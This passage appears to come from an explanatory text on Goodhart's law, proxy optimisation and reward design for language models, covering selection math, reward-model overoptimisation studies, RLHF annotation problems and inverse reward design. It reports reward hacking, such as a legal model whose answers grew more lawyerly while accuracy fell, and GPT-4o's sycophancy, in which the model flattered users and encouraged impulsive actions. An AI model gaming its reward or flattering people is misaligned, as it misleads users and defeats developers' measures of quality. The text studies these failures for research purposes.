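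The company can rely on this prediction as long as the new models resemble the old ones and the engineers' work stays much the same. It should keep comparing scores with accepted changes, since the relationship could weaken, especially quickly if developers began training their models to do well on the benchmark. The company also needs to know that accepted changes are a good outcome to predict. If its engineers accept code that later breaks, the benchmark may predict acceptance very well without predicting whether the code keeps working. So the purely predictive approach still needs a target, although the company can now observe it.

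Evidence from Alaa and colleagues suggests that MedQA would fail this test, because its scores did not rank models in order of their accuracy on hospital notes. The scores might still predict something else, such as how well a model answers students' questions, but a hospital would have to check.

Predictive evidence alone also doesn't support several other claims. The software company can't say that the winning model scored highest because it reasons better, since the score may reflect something else. It can't assume that the same model will be best at drafting contracts. If a developer finds a way to raise the score, the company can't assume that the model will write better code, because the change may not affect whatever made the score predictive. And a low score on a hacking benchmark doesn't show that a model can't hack, since it may have failed for an unrelated reason, such as the answer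 format.

A regular trend is some evidence that a metric measures more than noise, but it doesn't show what the metric measures, so it doesn't restore these claims. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), an early response to METR's work, suggests that the time horizon's clear trend is a sign that it measures something real. That something might be a mixture of reasoning, memory and skill with tools, which could also rise smoothly if all three were improving.

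This can matter even to someone who cares only about prediction. In January 2026, Kwa defended METR's long-run trend, in which the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every six to seven months. That implied AI would complete month-long tasks (167 working hours) in 2030. By November, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the best models could complete tasks of about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. Getting from 40 hours to 167 takes about two doublings, so at that rate AI would reach a working month in mid-2027.

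We may not be able to tell from past data which rate will continue. Moss found that four different growth curves fitted METR's data equally well but led to different forecasts. With one curve, the horizon reaches 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033; with another, it does so between mid-2028 and early 2032. To choose between them, a forecaster needs some idea of what is causing the horizon to grow and whether those causes will last, which requires a view about what the horizon measures.

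## What happens when a proxy is optimised

A benchmark that predicts well can stop doing so once developers train models to score highly on it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart described a similar problem in British monetary policy. Davies explains in the blog post *goodhart as epistemologist* that the money supply had kept a fairly stable relationship with prices and economic activity, but the relationship broke down when officials tried to control prices and activity through the money supply. Goodhart concluded that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...".

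The slogan about a measure that becomes a target is a later rewording of Goodhart's claim. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits the rewording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Strathern. The original claim was about a statistical regularity, which connects two quantities, such as the money supply and prices, but the slogan refers only to the measure.

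Davies points out that a thermostat's reading remains a good measure of a room's temperature even though the thermostat also controls that temperature. Similarly, the number of smallpox infections is a good measure of progress towards eliminating smallpox, however hard officials work to reduce that number. Davies concludes that Goodhart's law concerns proxies for things that nobody can observe directly, and recommends aiming at the thing itself where possible. Davies accepts that this doesn't remove every problem. For example, officials could hide smallpox cases, which would make the number of reported cases a poor proxy for the number of infections.

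### What the proxy failed to track

We can't say that a proxy has failed without saying what it failed to track. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, imagines a university department that measures its research success by the number of papers it publishes. Its members start flooding journals with variations of the same paper. The count is still accurate, but it no longer tracks how much original and significant work the department does. It might still be just as useful for tracking a different target, such as the department's spending on publication fees.

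*Proxy failure and poor measurement practices in psychological science* (Higgins, Gillett and colleagues, 2024) reports that some researchers have preferred measures of well-being that correlate more strongly with income, governance and freedom. They did so without first deciding whether well-being means happiness, life satisfaction, flourishing or something else. If one of these measures stopped correlating with income, nobody could tell whether it had become a worse measure of well-being.

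Even with a named target, "failed" can mean several things. Majka and El-Mhamdi distinguish four outcomes of selecting for higher and higher scores on a proxy:

| Goodhart effect | What happens as selection becomes stricter |
|---|---|
| None | The proxy stays correlated with the target among top scorers, and the target rises to its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation disappears, but the target still rises to its maximum |
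| Weak | The target's average stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The target falls to its minimum |

The 2.1 in Strathern's example could become less informative even if all the students were learning more, so its decline as a measure doesn't show that the pressure for good results did any harm.

### Four ways the link can break

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms, which often occur together:

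- **Regressional.** A very high score usually reflects noise as well as the target, so the target is lower than the score suggests. This happens with any inexact measure.
- **Extremal.** The link holds in the ordinary range but not at the extremes. An instrument may read too low in winds stronger than its makers planned for, so its usual relationship with wind damage breaks down in a severe storm.
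- **Causal.** An action changes the proxy without changing the target, or changes the relationship between them. A teacher who alters grades does not increase what pupils have learned. The drugs in the arrhythmia trial suppressed extra heartbeats but did not save lives.
- **Adversarial.** Someone with different aims exploits the proxy. In a story from colonial India that may not be true, officials paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

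The remedies differ too. More accurate measurement reduces the regressional effect, but it would not have made the heart drugs any safer.

### Choosing the best of 1,000

We can calculate the size of the regressional effect in a simple case. Each of 1,000 candidates has a score of

proxy = target + noise,

where the target and the noise are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The scores therefore have a variance of 2. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is about 3.24 × √2 = 4.6.

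Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for what to expect from the winner. With means of 0, it is

expected target = score × Var(target)/(Var(target) + Var(noise)).

Here the fraction is 1/2, so the winner's target averages about 2.3. The other 2.3 points are noise.

The winner's expected target is below its proxy score of 4.6, but the selection still helped. A candidate chosen at random would have an average target of 0, and one chosen with a perfect measure would average 3.2. Stricter selection would help more. With a million candidates, the winning score would be about 6.9 and the winner's target about 3.4. However, the correlation between proxy and target falls from .71 among all candidates to about .30 among the top 1% of scorers. Majka and El-Mhamdi would call this Goodhart effect benign, because stricter selection still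 raises the target. They show that the effect is still benign if the noise is correlated with the target, provided that the two are jointly normal and the target varies more than the noise.

### When large errors are common

The calculation depends on very large errors being extremely rare. Suppose a scoring bug adds 10 points to ten of the 1,000 candidates, chosen at random. One of those ten will win, so we are really choosing the best of ten, and the winner's target averages only 1.1. If the bug instead adds a different bonus to each, anywhere from 10 to 10,000 points, the candidate with the largest bonus will nearly always win, and its target will average about 0, no better than a random choice.

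A heavy-tailed distribution produces occasional enormous values like these without any bug. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the error is independent of the target and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold t rises,

E[target | target + error ≥ t] → E[target].

People who require higher and higher scores can end up with candidates who are only average on the target. Kwa and colleagues also prove that the target's average rises without limit as the required score rises, provided that the error is independent of the target and has a light enough tail, and that the target has no upper limit.

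*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works through a case in which the target is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is heavy-tailed. As selection becomes stricter, the average target value among the selected items first rises, then falls back to 0.5, its value without selection. The paper also derives a rough limit on how selective it is safe to be. If the proxy and target have a correlation of .99, the limit is selecting the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of .99995.

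This limit is too cautious for some targets. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave the target a heavy tail too, but lighter than the error's, the harm began only at about the top one in four million. If the target has the heavier tail, the proxy predicts the target very well at the extremes. Anyone using these results therefore needs to know about the target's extreme values, which are usually the hardest to observe.

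### When selection makes things worse

With independent noise, heavy tails can at worst cancel the gain from selection in the limit. Selection can do worse than a random choice only if the error depends on the target. Suppose the bug again adds 10 points to ten candidates, but only ones whose target is below −1. The winner's target now averages about −1.3. The proxy still correlates about .52 with the target among all candidates, so someone who checked only the correlation would think it was a moderately good proxy.

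El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that optimising a proxy can do unlimited harm to the target. In their example, the proxy's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the target, but its tail is heaviest for the worst candidates. Stricter selection on the proxy then lowers the average target value of the selected candidates without limit.

Even without heavy tails, selecting for high proxy scores can fail if the proxy's error depends on the true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the proxy measures unusually good and unusually bad candidates perfectly but makes large, normally distributed errors on candidates near the average. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from candidates near the average, so the gain in true value disappears.

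El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a more realistic source of dependence, in which a recommendation algorithm gradually changed what its user wanted and the measure of user satisfaction underestimated this influence. Measured and true satisfaction correlated at .8 across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, but the version that scored highest on the measure had a true score of 986, while the best version had 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe the simulation as suggestive rather than compelling because they chose its rules.

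### Features that the proxy leaves out

So far the candidates have been fixed. An optimiser that can change the world can also move resources from one thing to another, which can do harm even without noise. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this, and Neth examines when the model supports the conclusion that optimising a proxy is bad.

Neth distinguishes three kinds of proxy. A subset proxy uses only some of the features that matter, such as happiness when both happiness and beauty matter. A simplified proxy uses all of them but combines them too crudely, for example by adding them up when some should count more than others. A correlated proxy uses something that has no value of its own but tends to accompany what matters.

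The model describes a state of the world as a list of features, each with a lowest possible value. True utility, the target here, depends on all of them, but the model mainly deals with subset proxies, which depend on only some. Increasing any feature uses more of a limited resource, and increasing any feature the proxy covers raises the proxy. Both the proxy and resource use change smoothly enough that freeing a small amount of the resource allows a small improvement in the proxy.

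Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every feature the proxy omits is at its minimum in that state. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, the optimiser could reduce it slightly without affecting the proxy, then use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the original state could not have been the maximum.

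The proof does not require true utility to rise with every feature, so it also covers some correlated proxies, as Neth notes. If only x matters but the proxy is y, optimisation will drive x to its minimum, even if x and y were correlated beforehand.

In Neth's main example, x and y are happiness and beauty, neither can go below 0, and the budget is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

True utility is x + y and the proxy is x. Optimising the proxy leads to y = 0 and 2^x = 19, so x and true utility are both about 4.25. The best feasible state has x and y both at about 3.32, with a true utility of about 6.64.

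Whether this is harmful depends on where the optimiser started. From (3,3), true utility falls from 6 to about 4.25. From (2,2), it rises from 4 to about 4.25, even though beauty is completely neglected.

The optimiser's route also matters. Starting from (2,2), it could first use the spare budget to raise x to 4 without changing y, which would bring true utility to 6. It would then give up two units of beauty for the last quarter-unit of happiness. Someone who could tell only whether things were getting better or worse would know to stop at (4,2). Neth recommends this kind of early stopping but warns that the direction of change may be hard to judge, especially if harm takes time to appear.

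### How much of the target each claim needs

The theorem establishes where optimisation ends, but not that this outcome is bad. Neth considers three conditions that might justify that further conclusion.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a condition called compactness. It requires that, for every level of utility, the feasible states with at least that much utility form a closed and bounded set when the lower limits on features are ignored. Roughly, this means that nobody can keep reducing one feature forever, use the freed resources to increase another, and stay above a given level of utility. They prove that under this condition, optimising any subset proxy can push true utility below any chosen level, provided that some feature the proxy omits can fall far enough. In the example, if beauty could fall to −10 instead of 0, the proxy would rise only from 4.25 to 4.32, but true utility would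 drop to about −5.7.

Neth finds Compactness too weak because it only shows what would happen if the lower limits were low enough, and the (2,2) case satisfies it without ending in a loss. Neth also finds it too strong because it rules out any utility function with a lowest possible value, although proxies can clearly fail with such functions too.

Neth therefore proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires that every best feasible state has some feature omitted from the proxy above its minimum, so optimising the proxy never leads to a best state. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum at the start, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the start, so optimisation eventually makes things worse than they were. Minimal Balance holds in both versions of the example, but Actual Balance holds only in the version that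 starts at (3,3).

These conditions require different amounts of information about the target. For Minimal Balance, we only need to know which states are best. For Actual Balance, we need an ordering, which can be incomplete as long as it ranks the starting state against the states where the neglected feature is at its minimum. For Compactness, we need a scale on which the sizes of differences are meaningful, although its zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. If we replaced x + y with a formula that kept all states in the same order but squeezed utility between 0 and 1, Compactness would fail, while Minimal Balance and Actual Balance would be unaffected.

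Reward models score an AI's answers during training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that researchers mostly judge these models by their accuracy, the share of answer pairs that a model puts in the right order.

| Claim | What it requires of the target |
|---|---|
| Optimising the proxy does not lead to the best state | The best state |
| Optimising the proxy ends up worse than the start | An ordering |
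| A reward model ranks 80% of pairs correctly | An ordering |
| The winner of the selection averages 2.3 on the target | A full scale |
| Optimising the proxy costs 2.4 units compared with the best state | A full scale |

The claim that needs only an ordering is often enough to act on. Members of the imaginary department may doubt that research success has a numerical value but still agree that their work has got worse since they started counting papers. They need a full scale to judge whether the gain from a better measure outweighs what they would give up to get it. In the happiness example, optimising the true utility instead of the proxy gains 2.4 units of utility, so it would be worth giving up to that amount to make the switch.

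Neth's argument depends mostly on Actual Balance, which comes close to assuming that the end point is worse than the start. Neth accepts it on the grounds that the world is already somewhat well-rounded, and that neglected features contribute enough for their loss to outweigh any gain. This is plausible for a department that stops caring about originality, but less so for a hospital that neglects the colour of its walls, so people need to know something about the particular target to apply the argument. The model also assumes that the optimiser can control every feature, and it covers only the end of the process, so we can't use it to predict how soon the harm would begin.

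### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also compare the result of optimisation with a starting point, and use the comparison to define reward hacking. The starting point is a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving. A reward is a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward in the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising this proxy yields less true reward than the base policy does.

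One of their examples is traffic control. Under typical human driving, commutes are shorter when average speeds are higher, so average speed is a correlated proxy for short commutes. They describe a policy optimised for speed that achieves less true reward than typical human driving. This could happen if, for example, holding a few cars at a junction indefinitely kept everyone else moving fast.

Suppose the base policy is to choose a candidate at random, which gives an average target value of 0. The bug that favours bad candidates then leads to reward hacking, because the winner averages −1.3 even though the proxy correlates .52 with the target. Ordinary normal noise does not lead to reward hacking, because the winner still averages 2.3.

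This definition explains why a correlation in existing data is weak evidence that a proxy is safe to optimise. But what counts as reward hacking under it depends on the base policy, and if that policy is poor enough, very little does. For example, an optimiser that moved from (2,2) to (4.25, 0) would not count as reward hacking, even though it passed up a state with a true utility of 6.

### How much information a safe proxy must carry

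If the trouble comes from what the proxy leaves out, designers could try to include more. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calculates how much information about the true reward a proxy would need for a very capable optimiser to pursue it safely. "Safely" means that average true reward stays above a threshold no higher than an agent could expect if it knew nothing about the environment or the reward.

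Their result is a lower bound:

bits of information ≥ D/p.

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried. This chance is averaged over possible environments, and p is its value for the outcome that is easiest to achieve. D depends on the gap between the safety threshold and the true reward that an agent would get by maximising a reward unrelated to the true one. Roughly, D grows with the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. Because many safe outcomes will turn out to be impossible, the proxy has to identify about 1/p of them to be sure to include one the agent can achieve.

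For example, suppose the threshold is 0.5 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and the corresponding figure for an unrelated reward is 0.01. (This figure is the average plus half a standard deviation.) D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between coins that land heads with probabilities 0.5 and 0.01:

D = 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.3 bits.

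If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes.

Designers could easily supply that much, but Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be prohibitive. They suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might need millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, and they seem to overstate D, because picking out some safe outcome can take far less information than describing one in full. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, picking one out takes only about 10 bits by Marklund and colleagues' formula.

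The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting an agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. They argue that p could still be tiny. But people do generalise between very different situations, so the result is better evidence that the requirement grows as particular outcomes become harder to achieve than that any real system faces a requirement it cannot meet.

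They have a more encouraging result about limited optimisation. Under a mild condition, for any nonzero amount of information about the target, there is a proxy carrying that amount and a level of optimisation that together do better than the uninformed agent. The theorem gives no method for finding that level. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers cannot locate in advance the point where optimisation becomes harmful, so general-purpose AI needs a limit on how far they optimise it. This argument is strongest when nobody can measure the target. In experiments where researchers can measure it, they have sometimes predicted how it would change with further optimisation.

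### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI ran the best-known experiments of this kind. They wanted to know how much a language model's answers improve as it optimises a reward model, and when the answers start to get worse. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they treated one reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the true reward and called it the "gold" model. They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on those labels to serve as proxies.

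They optimised each proxy in two ways: by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, and by reinforcement learning, which trains the language model itself. To measure how far the optimised model had moved from the original, they used d, the square root of the KL divergence between the two models' answers. The gold score R followed these curves:

best of n: R = d(α − βd)

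reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The values of α and β depended on factors such as the size of the proxy. In the first curve, the gold score rises until d = α/(2β), then falls, returning to its starting value at twice that distance, while the proxy score keeps rising.

Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results well for n up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

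The fall in the gold score shows that independent normal noise can't be the whole explanation, because with that kind of noise the target always rises with the proxy. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two openly available reward models and mostly found light ones. They suspect that the errors depend on the target, so that answers which exploit a reward model's mistakes also tend to be bad. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) adds that mistakes about the best answers matter most. In its simple model, a proxy that ranked the best answers in reverse order looked acceptable under light optimisation but did badly under heavy optimisation. Mistakes in ranking the worst answers hardly matter because a strong optimiser rarely produces those answers.

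These experiments had an unusually well-defined target because the researchers chose it. The curves therefore show how far one reward model's scores can diverge from another's. If the gold model overrated long answers, longer answers would have counted as a real improvement. A curve measured against human preferences could have peaked earlier or later.

### What later work used as the target

Most later studies also used a model as the target. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) studied methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model. They found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted their results when GPT-4's judgments were the target. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier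 work relied on synthetic settings. Its own more realistic test used GPT-4o in place of human judges.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes comparing average proxy and gold scores as the standard method, and criticises it for missing disagreements about the highest-scoring answers. A strong optimiser will produce more and more of these answers, so two reward models could agree well on average and still give very different results when optimised.

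The most recent of these studies asks how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the possible answers as draws from a normal distribution, as in the selection example, with a standard deviation of σ. Leaving aside how far comparisons from one prompt help with another, they show that the target can improve by no more than about

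σ√(2 × min(K, log M)).

K is the largest KL divergence that the developer allows, and M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the second limit by only about 40%. Developers can also use the formula to decide when to stop optimising, by letting K grow in line with log M. Optimising beyond that point brings little benefit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

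This scaling law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons. But the target was again a reward model, this time with 70 billion parameters. This is good evidence about how well small models can learn a larger model's preferences. Whether the same rule holds for people depends partly on whether human preferences are as consistent as a fixed model's scores.

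*Better Call Reward* (2026) checked a model's answers to legal questions against known correct answers. Training raised the proxy reward, but accuracy on 320 questions held out of training fell by 43 percentage points. The model lost 141 correct answers and gained only 4, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Its answers also became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon, and a score for how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98.

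The researchers also tested accuracy early in training, on a smaller set of 84 questions:

| Training step (of 476) | Proxy reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

This fall in accuracy is stronger evidence of real harm than a fall in another model's score, but it comes from one legal model, and a correct answer is not the same as useful legal advice. Accuracy was already falling in the first tenth of training. Any early improvement, like that in Gao and colleagues' curves, was very short, so a developer who planned to stop at the peak would have had to check the answers almost from the start.

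## Designing a reward when the target is hard to state

Every question put to the legal model had a known answer, so the researchers who trained it could tell that it was getting worse. Most requests to an AI assistant have no answer key. Nobody has a formula for a good letter of condolence, for example, but most people can say which of two letters they prefer. Developers therefore often train language models on people's choices between answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

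### Training on comparisons

RLHF usually has four steps:

1. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. A person, known as an annotator, chooses the better one.
3. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which can then score any answer.
4. They train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

The third step normally relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

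probability of choosing A over B = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If A scores 1 point more than B, annotators should choose A about 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 points more, about 88% of the time. Developers adjust the reward model until these predictions match the annotators' choices as closely as possible.

In the fourth step, developers maximise the average score minus a penalty (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*). The penalty is a number they choose, β, times the KL divergence between the trained model and the original. The penalty keeps the model fairly close to the kinds of answers it gave before, which matters because scores are least trustworthy for answers unlike any the annotators saw.

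The Bradley–Terry formula infers how much better an answer is from how many people choose it. Suppose 90 of 100 annotators choose A over B because A has slightly nicer formatting. The formula gives A a lead of log(90/10), or about 2.2 points. Now suppose 60 of 100 choose C over D because D contains a dangerous mistake, which the other 40 overlook. C's lead is only log(60/40), or about 0.4 points. The language model would gain over five times as much reward from the formatting as from avoiding the mistake.

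### Three hidden assumptions

Developers who use these scores as a proxy for what people want are relying on a measurement model. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write that this model assumes that each annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining the responses of annotators who disagree recovers the true signal. They think these assumptions are plausible when one answer is clearly better, but much less so for questions about values, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral.

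**A preference exists.** In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their answers to the same questions at another time. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored AI answers out of 100. They found 683 cases in which the same person scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. One annotator saw the same reply to "Hello" three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100.

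Of the 136 inconsistent cases, the researchers examined 44 in which the prompt and answer were identical. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences that the annotator had constructed on the spot. For instance, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The 25 non-attitudes are 57% of the 44 cases, but this isn't an estimate of the share of all ratings that are meaningless, because these cases were already known to be inconsistent. The classification depended partly on whether the researchers thought the content gave anyone a reason to have a preference.

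**The wording of a task can change the preferences people express.** People choose differently when a doctor describes an operation as having a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate. To look for such effects in AI data, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request in more technical language.

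The second request mentioned increasing the reactor's power output, so the annotator may have taken it for ordinary engineering. That would still be a problem for developers, but it would mean the annotator misunderstood the prompt rather than changed their mind about sabotage.

Annotators can each be perfectly consistent with themselves and still measure different things. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another comforting, they may disagree about every answer to a grieving user. Repeating the questions won't reveal this, because each annotator will give the same response again.

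**Combining responses recovers the signal.** Suppose A is better than B, and 80% of annotators who have an opinion choose A. The other 40% of the annotators have no opinion. If they choose at random, A's total share is

0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%.

The reward model will underestimate A's lead but still rank it first. But if everyone without an opinion chooses the longer answer, and B is longer, A's share falls to 48% (0.6 × 80%). The reward model will then rank B first, and hiring more annotators of the same kind will make developers more confident in the wrong ranking.

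The PluriHarms ratings contain some evidence of errors that don't cancel out. The less consistent half of the annotators rated harm about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

This doesn't establish that the new verdicts were better. Someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 will look consistent and have a high average, which could explain part of the difference. Removing inconsistent people could remove some genuine values along with the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues have not yet shown that filtering or reweighting annotators produces a better reward model.

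### Checking whether the preferences are real

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks of consistency, along with other methods for finding out how annotators interpret the question:

| What to check | How | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Repeat a question in a later session | The annotator has no stable preference |
| Wording | Ask about the same content in different words | The wording shaped the preference |
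| Order | Swap the positions of the answers | The annotator is choosing the easiest option |
| Related questions | Ask several questions about the same value | The annotator has no settled view of it |
| Interpretation | Interview annotators and compare how different groups respond to each question | People understand the question differently |

The remedy depends on the result. Developers should exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, rewrite questions that people interpret differently, and keep genuine disagreements about values. An average of opposing values may not match anyone's views, so developers may need to allow different answers for different users.

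An annotator's choices can vary somewhat even when the underlying preference is real but weak. An annotator who chooses A in 75% of contexts gives useful information if the changes reflect different legitimate considerations. But if the choice depends on which answer appears first, a reward model trained on it will learn something irrelevant. Developers can't distinguish these two kinds of variation using a statistical model that treats both as random noise.

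These checks cost money because annotators must answer more questions. Developers could start by repeating a small sample of questions, which would at least show which topics produce stable judgments. The existing evidence comes from ratings of single items, and people may be more consistent when they compare two answers. Developers should therefore run the checks on the task they use.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

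Users of a released product also give feedback, and far more of it than paid annotators do. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong with an answer. But users sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. In measurement terms, the rating was a proxy for answer quality, and agreeableness was a source of irrelevant variance.

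OpenAI had already been using other reward signals, and its main one had kept sycophancy in check. It believes that the new signal and other changes, taken together, weakened the main signal's influence. Some made-up figures show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. The total rewards then depend on the weight of the users' ratings:

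| Weight of users' ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The better answer loses once users' ratings make up more than 20% of the reward, even though neither signal has changed.

OpenAI's tests before release failed to stop the update. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good, but none of those required before a release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their responses with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. However, the measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that OpenAI had added to training. An answer that won approval through flattery could do well in both training and the A/B test, so their agreement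 was weak evidence of quality.

Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It finished the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to reduce the problem, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help if people come to regret bad advice, but they may never discover that it was bad. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let testers' concerns block one even when the metrics looked good.

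The episode does not isolate the effect of thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and suspected that several changes, including ones to memory and the use of fresher data, had combined to cause the problem. To measure the effect of the ratings, OpenAI would have to train otherwise identical models with and without them.

### Comparing the alternatives

A designer can get a reward from several sources, and each assumes something different about the target:

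| Source of the reward | Target it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Stable preferences that the choices reveal | The model learns to win approval |
| A written reward treated as evidence | A true reward that the designer served well in familiar situations | Something important is missing from the possibilities considered |
| A rubric | A composite of the listed criteria | The list is incomplete, or the judge applies it badly |
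| An automatic check | An outcome that a program can verify | The model passes without doing the intended work |
| A description in words | The intentions and values that the words express | The words leave hard cases open, and training still needs a proxy |

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and co-authors proposed inverse reward design in 2017. They started from the premise that a designer chooses a reward with particular situations in mind, so the reward is good evidence of what the designer wants in those situations and poor evidence elsewhere.

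In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a goal, preferably along dirt paths rather than over grass. The designer tests a reward on maps that contain only dirt, grass and the goal, and it works well. The robot then encounters lava, which the designer never thought about. Since the reward does not penalise lava, a robot that follows the reward literally will drive straight through it.

A robot that uses inverse reward design considers many possible true rewards. For each one, it calculates how likely the designer would have been to write the reward it was given:

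P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(βV).

V is the true reward the robot would earn on the training maps by following the written reward, and β is how good the designer is at choosing the written reward. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to compute how probable each possible true reward is.

For example, suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to crossing lava being worth −10, 0 or +10. The training maps had no lava, so the designer would have been equally likely to write the same reward in all three cases. The reward therefore leaves the robot's uncertainty about lava unchanged.

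Now suppose the direct route takes 4 steps and crosses lava once, the route around the lava takes 8 steps, and each step reduces the reward by 1. The direct route's total reward is −14, −4 or +6, depending on the true value of lava, and the longer route's is −8. The direct route's average is −4, so a robot that maximises the average will still cross the lava. A cautious robot compares the worst cases, −14 and −8, and goes around. So the method must make the robot cautious as well as uncertain about the reward.

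The result changes if the designer tested the robot on this same map. Suppose the designer chose between a reward that sends the robot across the lava and one that sends it around, and β is 1. If lava were worth −10, the designer would have chosen the first reward with a probability of only 1/(1 + e⁶), or about 0.2%. If lava were worth 0 or +10, that probability would be at least 98%. After seeing the first reward, the robot should lower its probability that lava is worth −10 from 33% to about 0.1%.

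This approach makes careful use of what the designer tested, but it can be badly wrong if the designer didn't notice what happened in a test. The robot also has to distinguish lava from dirt, because it can't be uncertain about the value of a feature it doesn't represent. And a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar may be useless in a place where most things are unfamiliar. Designers can reduce that problem by letting the robot ask a person, whose answers add to the information in the original reward.

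### Rubrics

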